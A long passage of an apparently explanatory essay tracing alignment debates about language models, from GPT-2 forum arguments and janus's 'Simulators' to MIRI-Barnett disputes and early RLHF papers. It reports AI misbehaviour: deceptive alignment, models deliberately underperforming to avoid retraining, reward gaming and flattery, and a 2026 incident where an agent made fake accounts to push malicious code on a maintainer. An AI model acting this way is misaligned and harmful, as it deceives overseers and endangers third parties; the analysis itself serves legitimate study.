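Byrnes also argued that neural networks are bad at some calculations that ordinary programs do well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible moves using code that engineers wrote by hand. He guessed that a generic network that had to learn the same search might run it a million times less efficiently. After Branwen objected, Byrnes admitted that he had framed this too broadly and that it applied only to particular designs. A commenter on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer* replied that transformers could already do more complicated calculations than older networks, and that a later design might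 well manage a search too.

The limit on thinking time turned out to be the easiest to get around. When a model writes out its working, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a thousand tokens of working give a 96-layer model up to 96,000 layers of calculation in sequence. Transformers have mostly overcome the limit on new ideas too, since they now find original proofs that are more than a couple of steps from anything people had written. But their training involves much more than text prediction, and Byrnes was right that a model does not permanently learn a concept by reading about it in a prompt. In 2023 he added a warning that readers should not assume he still agreed with all or even most of the post.

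### A predictor that imitates alignment researchers

Some people hoped to use GPT-N, if it became that capable, to solve the alignment problem. In February 2019, days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas suggested a way to do this in *Implications of GPT-2*, a post of a few sentences. The post described a Turing test in which a human judge writes one half of the transcript and a future GPT writes the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, then with a suitable prompt the model could stand in for an alignment researcher.

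Generating text takes far less computing power than training, so one could then run a great many of these researchers. Gurkenglas proposed arranging them in HCH, a scheme devised by Paul Christiano in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Such a system appealed because it might reach superhuman ability without becoming the kind of maximiser that alignment researchers had feared.

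Several readers doubted that GPT-2 was a step in this direction at all. One was fairly sure that it could not even sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2. The reader later became less sure, because "2,3" is probably more common on the web than "3,2", and used finding the median of five numbers as the example instead. GPT-3's arithmetic greatly weakened this objection, and current models can easily answer such questions.

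The same reader then looked for a way a pure predictor could become dangerous. Suppose training produced a system whose goal was to minimize the loss on its current prediction. It might write something that caused people to run it many more times on very easy text. Because it could not tell those runs from the current one, it could expect that it was probably already in an easy one.

Gurkenglas replied that nothing in training would encourage this, because a model's guesses during training do not affect which text comes next. The habit would only make its predictions worse. The reader eventually agreed that the story was better described as a problem of inner optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues would describe the problem in roughly the same way a few months later. The training objective does not reward such schemes, but training might produce something that pursues them anyway.

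Another objection was that a perfect predictor would give disappointing answers. One forum commenter pointed out that a stronger GPT-2, given the opening "A brilliant solution to the AI alignment problem is", would write what an average internet user would think brilliant. Wentworth made much the same point about fusion generators the following year. Someone suggested a better opening, in which the writer claims to have won both the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, the highest honours in computer science and mathematics, and to have had an incredible insight the night before.

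That might not help much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who announce a solution to a hard problem really has one, and that one in 100 of those people would mention such prizes, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. The boast is then ten times as common among the people who are right. But of every 100,000 people who announce a solution, only 100 have one, and 1 of them boasts, along with about 100 of the others. A perfect predictor would therefore continue the boast with a real solution about 1 per cent of the time. In fact nobody had won both prizes, so a text that opened this way would more likely be fiction.

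The commenter who raised the problem thought that any more useful version would lead back to Christiano's research, which aimed to imitate an organisation of people instead of a lone genius. Each imitated person would do a small task of a kind that people often do well, so the model would never have to predict a brilliant text.

The person who proposed the prizes also gave a general reason not to worry. They argued that GPT-2 was neutral or good, because either it could be improved enough to help with alignment, or it could not and so did not matter for powerful AI. But this leaves out a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, whether or not it is also good at alignment research.

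### Gao's two futures

By 2021 some of the people arguing about GPT-N had trained large language models themselves. Leo Gao belonged to EleutherAI, a volunteer group building an open model like GPT-3. He had already argued in *Building AGI Using Language Models* that text encodes information about the entire world, whereas a Go program learns only about a board. In June 2021 he asked in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* what a model would have to contain to predict text perfectly.

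Gao used Wikipedia to illustrate three ways a model could learn to predict text. It could learn only which words go with which, learn about sunsets and geese and the people who look at them and write articles, or simulate every particle on Earth, including the editors. All three would produce the same articles. For Wikipedia alone, the first method requires the fewest resources. But if the training text also includes tweets, a model of word patterns has to learn almost everything again, while a model of people needs only small additions. Gao therefore expected that more varied data would push a network towards concepts like our own.

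This partly answers orthonormal. A mimic's internal workings may differ from the original's, but some differences become harder to maintain when the data is varied enough. Gao cared about this because a model that had learned only word patterns might look equally capable and then fail once the world changed, and an AI built from that model might itself cause the change. He admitted he had little experimental evidence.

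Gao then described two ways the scaling curves might end. In one, loss stops falling at the predicted rate, models never learn to reason well enough to be useful, and people give up. In the other, loss keeps falling until only the inherent unpredictability of text is left. Gao thought the second outcome would come with little warning. Like Branwen, he expected a model to make the easy gains first, so it might spend a long time memorising the names of towns before it improved much at logic. Once it ran out of easy gains, its reasoning could improve quickly while the loss curve looked much the same as before, though he expected tests of reasoning to show the change.

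Gao also thought that selecting even slightly for coherence might greatly improve a model's output. Picking the best of *n* samples applies about log₂ *n* bits of selection. OpenAI's unicorn story was the best of ten, which is only 3.3 bits, and hand-picked samples read much better than ordinary ones. Gao wrote that highly intelligent models would arrive sooner if somebody found a training method that rewarded logic directly. Developers later did roughly this when they rewarded models for correct answers.

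Gao seriously considered using a model to imitate researchers. The model could emulate Einstein at a thousand times normal speed, or a group of people working together. He did not think this would be safe in any strong sense, since people have biases and conflicting desires. But he thought emulated people might be better than most alternatives and good enough to work on a lasting solution.

### Simulators

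Gao still thought of GPT-N as something one might turn into an oracle or a person. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, the essay *Simulators* argued that researchers needed a new category for such a model. The pseudonymous writer janus published it while at the alignment company Conjecture.

Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* (2023) uses global warming to explain the old categories. An agent that wants to stop global warming tries to do so without instructions. A genie sends an angry letter to the coal industry when someone tells it to, then waits. An oracle answers a question about how best to stop global warming, then waits for the next question. Alignment researchers had spent much of the 2010s arguing over which was safest.

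According to janus, GPT was not an oracle, a genie or an agent. An oracle tries to be right, but GPT is trained to be realistic, which includes predicting people's mistakes. A genie follows orders, but following orders is only one of the many patterns in human writing. An agent was the closest match, because GPT could write characters who planned and persuaded. But it could also write two characters with opposite goals in the same scene and drop both when the scene ended, so janus did not treat their goals as GPT's own. The philosopher David Chalmers had described GPT-3 in 2020 as a chameleon that could take the shape of many different agents.

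janus called the model a simulator and the things it writes about simulacra. The comparison is with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics do not know the material, because another student who obeys the same laws may pass. For janus it was just as much of a mistake to say that GPT had got a question wrong. A particular prompt had set up a particular character, and that character had got it wrong. This accounts for many of the surprises of 2020, when testers kept finding that GPT-3 could do things it had failed at with an earlier prompt.

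janus also proposed a counterpart to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to its own limits. Becoming a better predictor does not make it a more determined agent, since a good predictor also has to predict fools and the weather.

The arithmetic of the loss helps to explain why a predictor differs from something that maximises. Suppose that a text continues with "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. A system rewarded for guessing correctly should say "yes" every time. A language model that gives "yes" 70 per cent has an average loss of

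0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61

If the model instead gives "yes" a probability of 99 per cent, its average loss rises to 1.39, because the loss is large whenever the answer is "no". Training therefore rewards the model for reproducing the mixture of answers, including the inconsistency in what people write.

If GPT were an agent whose only goal was to predict well, janus thought, it should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Training gives GPT no reason to do these things. GPT writes nothing during training, so it cannot influence which text comes next, as Gurkenglas had noted. janus contrasted this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network draws pictures and another tries to spot the fakes. One picture-drawing network, trained on anime, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw.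 It controlled what it would be judged on, and training had taught it to use that control.

The argument concerns what training rewards, and janus said the argument would fail if training produced a model with some other goal. *Simulators* therefore left open the scenario that Hubinger and colleagues described, though it made that scenario seem less natural for a text predictor than for a system trained by reward.

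The essay had a large influence, which some readers thought was bad. A later LessWrong reviewer called its core thesis wrong and gave the example of a web page that prints a hash followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The page's writer had the text first, so a model that retraced the writer's steps would have no way to predict the text from the hash. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2023, that predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it. The reviewer also thought GPT-4 often just solved the problem in front of it, without simulating anybody.

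Defenders replied that the reviewer had taken "simulator" too literally. In their reading, the text is the state of the simulation, and the model supplies a rule for getting from one state to the next. This is true almost by definition and explains little of what happens inside the network. janus sometimes seemed to mean more, for instance in writing that training pushes a model to reverse-engineer the laws behind its data. The weaker reading is safer and still useful, because it keeps people from treating one character's opinions as the model's.

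### What further training did to the picture

The models that most people have used since ChatGPT are text predictors that developers trained further, or "post-trained", to behave as one particular assistant. janus had listed the effect of such training as an open question.

The most developed answer that keeps janus's picture is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user who talks to Claude is then talking to something like a character in a story. Marks, Lindsey and Olah support this with evidence from the models' behaviour, from how training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere, and from studies of what happens inside the networks. Anthropic's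 summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, describes how Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Training for helpfulness does not easily explain this, but it makes sense if the Assistant grew out of human characters.

The idea may also explain emergent misalignment. Envisioning's *Persona selection model* describes how a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as code with security holes, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code than a helpful one is, so the training may have moved the model towards the malicious character. If the model had learned only to write bad code, there would be less reason to expect the change to spread.

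In October 2026, Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* described an experiment on a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and that score became its reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed to have feelings, others became Party loyalists, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Most gave largely consistent answers to different questions, as one would expect of a character. But some wrote word salad, and one began announcing that its answers deserved full marks, which looks more like a trick for getting reward than a personality. Zhong called it a toy project, and a model this small may be easier to change than a large one.

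The argument in *Simulators* looks weaker for models whose training rewards results. janus could argue that GPT's training did not depend on the consequences of its words, because GPT wrote nothing during training. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes whole answers or takes long series of actions, and its reward depends on how they turn out, which puts it in the same position as the network that learned to hide hands. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a change that fits this, although a model could also become less like people in general by settling into one unusual character.

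Both accounts can explain why the models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a high score would get them retrained. The Assistant may have been playing a familiar part, since many stories feature machines that protect themselves. Or training may have produced a goal that the model pursues through whatever character it is given, which would be much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues feared. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training text, which should help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. They leave open whether their account will hold as developers do more post-training. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists both work on the ideal persona for Claude and an October 2026 report on actions by Claude that nobody intended, so the company is not relying on the persona alone.

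The hope of imitating people has also returned. Gwern Branwen (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposed personal models that emulate one user's values and preferences, to extend what the user can do without replacing them. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, argued that a model which faithfully did what a certain person would do would be aligned to that person almost by definition. Biddulph thought such a model could transform society without being the most capable system possible, but warned that many fast copies of a person could still do great harm. Biddulph's proposal answers Gurkenglas's old critics fairly well, since a model trained to be one particular researcher does not have to predict what an average writer would find brilliant. Competition is a problem for the proposal, because it assumes that the most capable AIs are pure human simulators,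 and developers have already found that they can make a model more capable by rewarding it for results.

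## Arguments about whether a model that knows human values is easier to align

Older writing on AI risk had stressed that people value too many things for anyone to list. GPT-3 had learned a great deal about what people value without such a list, and in 2020 some readers thought this removed one of the main reasons to worry.

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the point to paperclip maximizers, which it defined as powerful systems that pursue a goal without a good model of human psychology, intent and ethics. The post argued that if GPT-3 could imitate how people write, a similar model could probably imitate how they judge. An AI could then consult a simulated person before it acted, asking, for example, "Would Jean-Luc Picard approve of turning everything into paperclips?" The simulation of Picard, a fictional starship captain, would say no, and people wouldn't have to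 agree on a theory of ethics first.

The only commenter objected to the definition. They understood the main worry to be that nobody had a precise way to make an AI care about human preferences, however well it modelled them. The field's slogan for this was "The genie knows, but doesn't care", from an essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The Picard scheme does depend on more than a good imitation of Picard, because the AI also has to ask him, describe its plan fairly and obey his answer.

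### Koalas and people who label koalas

John Maxwell raised the same challenge under Wentworth's post on prompts, complaining that the arguments were shifting. He said the original case had rested on the complexity of value, and "no one seems to have noticed" that GPT did a lot to invalidate it. Now, he said, people were treating GPT-3's need for a few examples to identify what its user wanted as an alignment problem.

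Wentworth answered that the complexity of human values had never been about prediction. A perfect physical simulation of some people would contain everything there is to know about their values and would predict their behaviour very well. But nobody could use it to learn what those people value without first finding the values among the simulated atoms. He expected GPT-style models to have a milder version of this problem, with values spread across many internal components and no single component that activates when people get what they want.

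Maxwell thought this argument proved too much. Engineers routinely take a network trained on other animals and teach it to recognise koalas with a little further training, so he reasoned that finding relevant knowledge inside a network could not be very hard. He thought knowledge of human values might be harder to find than knowledge useful for recognising koalas, but only as a matter of degree.

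Wentworth largely agreed, and applied his worry to koalas too. A network trained on labelled photographs is rewarded for predicting the label, which is slightly different from recognising the animal. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows a wombat that a careless person has labelled "koala". A program that recognises koalas perfectly will match 99 of the labels, but one that also models the careless person can match all 100, so with enough computing power, training will favour the second program. This hardly matters for koalas, but with human values it could produce an AI that aims at whatever gets the label "good" instead of what is good for people.

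Maxwell suggested choosing new examples on which the two programs disagree, or letting an AI act only where all its different notions of human values agree. These precautions are sensible when people can label the examples correctly, but they help less when the AI's plans are too complicated for anyone to label. Wentworth thought a network would probably use the ordinary human concept under a wide range of conditions, but nobody could tell whether a given network was within that range. By the end, the two disagreed mostly about how much to rely on luck and engineering.

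Sammy Martin and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether ability and alignment improve together. Martin observed that GPT-3 was useful without being robustly aligned, but that its poor alignment limited its usefulness. If poor alignment generally makes models less useful, developers have a commercial reason to fix it as they go. But customers will pay only to fix the failures they notice, so a model that did excellent work and occasionally did something terrible without anyone noticing could still sell very well.

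### What people at MIRI said they had expected

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, and his colleague Bensinger wrote that they too would have predicted that GPT-3 could give the answers people call "aligned" to simple ethical word problems. "That's never where we thought the difficulty of the alignment problem was," they added, and they urged critics to ask MIRI for its predictions before announcing that it had been wrong. But they admitted that MIRI's staff had been slow to see how far deep learning might go.

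A critic in the comments was often frustrated by the same misunderstanding, but thought Yudkowsky's writing invited it and contained some failed predictions. In an old comment, Yudkowsky had discussed an AI that describes the effects of its plans. The AI has two plans for getting a grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection, and Yudkowsky asked whether it would know that the music was worth mentioning. He was discussing systems weak enough to be safe. The critic pointed out that GPT-3 was certainly weak enough and already knew enough about people's values to flag the music.

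Soares agreed about GPT-3 and the music. He said he read the example, "perhaps ahistorically", as being about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants. But he did not accept that good behaviour in weak systems was much evidence about strong ones. He went back to the example of evolution, where an observer could have watched chimpanzees have plenty of children without foreseeing that their cleverer relatives would not care about spreading their genes.

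The critic replied that Soares's theory seemed to rule out nothing "until the end of days". If so, Soares could reasonably keep his view as language models improved, but other people had little reason to accept it unless he argued for it further. Soares conceded that each day's evidence slightly favored people who had predicted each small step, though not by enough to change his mind much. The critic's point is a good one, because if a theory implies that nothing informative will happen before the disaster, it may be true, but its supporters can't cite the preceding years of calm as evidence for it.

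### Barnett's reading of the older texts

The dispute became much more heated after GPT-4 appeared in 2023. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should now see alignment as easier than it had previously thought. He began by saying that he was not making the usual criticism, that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values. Many of the people who replied argued against that claim anyway.

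Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called value identification. He took this to mean obtaining an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still not provide such a function, since it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. He agreed that making an AI care about the function was a separate, unsolved problem.

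Yudkowsky first answered a claim that Barnett had said he was not making. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any person, to predict what people would approve of. He said he had always distinguished between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences, and that MIRI's arguments were "always in every instance" about preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values mattered because an AI's preferences would have to contain a great deal of detail, and engineers had no reliable way to put even one simple thing into them.

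| Claim | Did MIRI make it, according to Barnett? | Did MIRI make it, according to Yudkowsky and Bensinger? |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would not understand human values | No | No |
| It is hard to get a usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person | Yes, as one of two hard problems | Perhaps hard, but never the main problem |
| It is hard to make an AI pursue what people value | Yes | Yes, and this is the main problem |

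Only the middle row is in dispute, and the texts Barnett quotes support him fairly well on it. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his talk about the broom, he called the film a pretty realistic depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out things Mickey cared about. A 2017 MIRI research agenda contains both halves of the argument within a few sentences. It warns that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" may still not pursue them, then calls writing out those goals for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

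Even Bensinger's slogan partly supports Barnett. In the essay, the genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote down, but not about what they meant by it. The worry is that the goal will be badly specified, and models that respond to what people mean are some evidence against that.

MIRI's old standard may have been higher than Barnett's, though. Arbital is a reference site with many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment, and the requirement on one of its pages is a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. GPT-4 does not do this. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. In Yudkowsky's own essay on wishes, a badly worded wish gets the wisher's mother thrown out of a burning building. Barnett pointed out that the essay refers to capturing "all the judgments you would make", which are the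 judgements of an ordinary person.

A commenter called Gallabytes shifted the argument to the systems that come before superintelligence. Everyone agreed that a superintelligence would understand people, but Gallabytes thought Yudkowsky had expected this understanding to arrive only at about the same time as superintelligence, too late to be of any use. There is some evidence for that in Yudkowsky's applause in 2010 for somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger also acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had foreseen models as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 coming so early. But he was pretty sure that if Yudkowsky had been told this in 2008, he would not have replied that it solved a major part of the problem.

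A later reviewer of the post gave what is probably the fairest history. Around 2007, people on the forum thought that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone first. Language models showed that a much weaker system could do this approximately. On this account, MIRI's researchers had reason to change their minds, though they had never held the view that their cruder critics mocked. The reviewer also thought many people had already changed their minds when GPT-3 came out.

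Barnett restated his point a year later without relying on what MIRI had written. He recalled that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly expected an AI to follow its assigned goal so literally that the result would be disastrous. He argued that this expectation was wrong, at least for existing systems, because language models usually follow instructions as the user intended.

### From knowing to caring

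Barnett and his critics agreed that an AI might know what people value and not act on it. They disagreed about how much that knowledge helps with alignment, and the comments on his post contain several attempts to work this out.

One participant put the argument in terms of how much information it takes to specify a goal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a goal has to get 100 independent yes-or-no details right. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals, or about 10³⁰, so training is very unlikely to hit the correct one by chance. But if the AI already has a concept that covers all 100 details, and it is one of about a thousand concepts the AI might adopt as its goal, picking it out takes only about ten bits instead of 100. A short piece of code that says "call GPT and ask it what's good" could then replace the long list of details.

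Bensinger replied that telling an AI to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. His critics called the analogy bad. They said a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the AI could follow its whole train of thought. This answers Bensinger's analogy, but a short description of the right goal is useful only if training tends to find it. As another reply noted, what matters is which of the goals that would do well in training is simplest for a network that already understands the world. "Do whatever the raters will approve of" is also short, and Wentworth's careless labeller gives some reason to think that training might produce that goal instead.

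Bensinger's more important argument was that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will fail at many tasks, so any training that makes it capable will tend to correct the mistake. But an AI can be an excellent chemist while being indifferent to human welfare, so developers have to instill good preferences deliberately.

The commenter 1a3orn objected that this depends on what the developers train on. If half the training examples test whether the model does the right thing, bad preferences lower its score as much as false beliefs do. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise diamonds. It might come to want digits of pi instead, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get them for now. It would then score exactly as well as an AI that really wanted diamonds. Hubinger and colleagues had described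 this in 2019 as deceptive alignment. The scenario is coherent, but 1a3orn could fairly reply that this doesn't make it likely, and that a model learns whatever habits its training rewards, including considerate ones.

Some commenters doubted that predicting and preferring were separable in a language model. GPT-4 acts only by producing text, so predicting a helpful answer and giving one are in a sense the same act. One commenter asked for evidence that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not hold them. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly sided with MIRI, was willing to grant that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the hard problem was to make *powerful* AIs care *robustly*, so that they go on caring in new situations and under much more pressure to get results. He said he would change his mind if someone built a language model that nobody could trick into ignoring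 its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

Yudkowsky thought language models improved the odds slightly, because an AI that thought in English sentences would be easier to understand. He thought the rise of deep learning hurt the odds much more, because its networks are so opaque. He also doubted that everyday morality should govern a superintelligence. He would have preferred concepts such as low impact, meaning that the AI changes little beyond its task, but said these were not in the training text because people do not have such values. A reader answered that people write about these concepts too, so a model can learn them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the model would act on them.

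### A model that attacked a software project

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with open access to the internet and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and often recognised that what it was doing was harmful.

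The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. Mythos 5 submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that it wrote to the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." The attack did no real-world harm. Anthropic did its own analysis and, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, judged the behaviour severe.

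In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so the model may have acted as it did because it thought the whole thing was an exercise. When they later replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Yet when the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often said that the attack would be harmful.

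This is close to what MIRI's side had predicted, a system that can give the right answer to an ethical question and then not act on it. It also counts against Barnett's restated claim. If Mythos 5 attacked the project to complete its test, as seems likely, it behaved rather like the broom, pursuing an assigned task well past anything its users wanted. Barnett had said only that models *usually* do what people mean, and most of the runs had no such incident. But when an agent can reach the whole internet, one bad run may be enough to cause serious harm.

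The case is weaker evidence for an AI with a hidden goal of its own, like the one that wanted digits of pi. Heavy training to finish tasks could produce the same behaviour in a model that has some concern for other people but not enough to hold back, which is closer to Kovarik's version of the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

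AISI's result also gives the Picard proposal some support. The model that carried out the attacks could often identify them as harmful when asked, so a second copy that saw each planned action and could block it might have stopped many of them. However, the model could not always identify the attacks as harmful, and an agent prepared to deceive a maintainer with fake accounts might also mislead the second copy about its plans.

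## Training experiments by alignment researchers

Developers have to train a model to act on what people value, even if it already knows what that is. Some alignment researchers at OpenAI began trying this on GPT-2 in 2019, when most of the forum debate was about models that nobody had built. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others had published the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games.

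### From comparisons to a reward

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model wrote four continuations of the same passage, and a paid rater picked the best. The team had earlier asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good raters often used the scale differently from each other, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

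The team then trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number. In the two-answer version that later studies used, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A is one point ahead, the formula gives 73 per cent, and if it is two points ahead, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. The reward model is needed because people are slow. GPT-2 practised on two million continuations, and the team never had more than about 60,000 human judgements for any task.

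In the last step, a reinforcement learning program adjusts the language model to raise the average value of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives the continuation a probability of π(y | x), and the original model gave it ρ(y | x). The second term penalizes drifting from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training raises the probability of a continuation from one in a thousand to one in ten, the ratio of π to ρ is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46 points. When the team rewarded cheerful text without the penalty in a test, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

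If training worked perfectly, the final model would give each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.5, an extra point of score would multiply a continuation's probability relative to the others by about 7.4. In theory, then, RLHF changes how often a model writes things it could already have written. This became important in arguments about whether RLHF had made models more aligned.

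RLHF worked well with little data for simple changes of style. After a model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred its "vividly descriptive" continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. A model trained to be cheerful continued a scene in a police station three times, and each time the officer smiled at the visitors.

The model did less well at summaries. Trained on 60,000 judgements, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 per cent of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Raters preferred its news summaries to ones written by people 84 per cent of the time, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own check, 29 of 30 news summaries contained only claims that the article supported, against 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2.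 But the researchers had wanted good summaries, and they suspected that hurried raters had rewarded copying because it is easy to check. Wentworth worried about the same kind of mistake, giving the example of a careless person who labels a wombat "koala".

The team also accidentally flipped the sign of the reward when changing the code, so that training favoured the text people would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too, so the model still wrote natural English. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, similar to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production.

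### Better summaries, and too much of a good thing

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own "TL;DR" lines. The researchers put most of their extra effort into training the raters, answering their questions in a chat room and checking their work. Raters came to agree with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent.

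After training on about 65,000 comparisons, a model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate those summaries did so 43 per cent of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for the RLHF models by about five points, but a version with 6.7 billion parameters still beat the posters about 65 per cent of the time. The models also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

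The comparison with imitation is not entirely fair. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of raters' time on judging which summaries were better, and could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality summaries to imitate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the careful human work rather than from the use of judgments. But a person can often judge a summary faster than write one, so judgments would be attractive even if they were no more informative than written summaries.

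Their most important result for alignment came from deliberately training too hard against a reward model. They took an early reward model and trained a series of language models against it, each with a lighter penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries improved at first, but with more training the predicted scores kept rising while people's actual opinion of the summaries fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The reward model had been trained on only a narrow range of summaries, and hard training pushed the language model towards unfamiliar ones that the reward model overrated. When they instead optimized for an older automatic measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference, quality stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. Human feedback was therefore a better target than the older measure, but developers could not optimize for it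 without limit.

The penalty keeps a model near the range where the scores are reliable, but people still have to notice when the model has drifted too far. Anyone can spot a bad Reddit summary. Flattery is also fairly easy to spot, but OpenAI still released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, which it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

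### A first look inside

Researchers can use RLHF to change what a model writes without understanding how the model works. In August 2020 nostalgebraist published the "logit lens", a simple way to look inside GPT-2.

GPT-2 turns each token into a long list of numbers, then alters the list in a series of layers, 48 in the largest version. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. nostalgebraist applied this calculation to the lists from earlier layers. The results are roughly what GPT-2 would have predicted if it had stopped at those layers.

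GPT-2's earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Slightly later layers gave shallow predictions, such as words of the right part of speech, and the middle layers often gave fairly good ones, which the remaining layers refined. The layers almost never decoded to the input token. GPT-2 seemed to convert the input into a rough prediction almost at once, whereas nostalgebraist had half expected the input to survive for a while and change gradually.

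The lens shows the model's guess at each layer but not the reasoning that produced it. Nonsense in an early layer might just mean that the information there is in a different format, and other researchers later found that the lens worked poorly on some models unless they trained a separate translation for each layer. Still, it offered a way to investigate Yudkowsky's question about John and the parentheses. If a model works out the right answer and then writes the mistake a weak pupil would make, the right answer might show up in the middle layers and disappear before the end. Nobody outside OpenAI could look for this in GPT-3, because the company had not released the model's parameters. In 2023 Danny Halawi and colleagues found something similar in other models, where predictions taken from the middle layers were more accurate than the final ones when a prompt contained wrongly labelled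 examples.

### Cotra's proposal

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for much more work on real models. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* starts from the idea that a model may already contain more knowledge about some subject than its supervisors have. Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text, but it would answer a patient's question with whatever text might plausibly come next on a web page. Supervisors who aren't doctors can't easily tell whether the model is giving the best advice it can.

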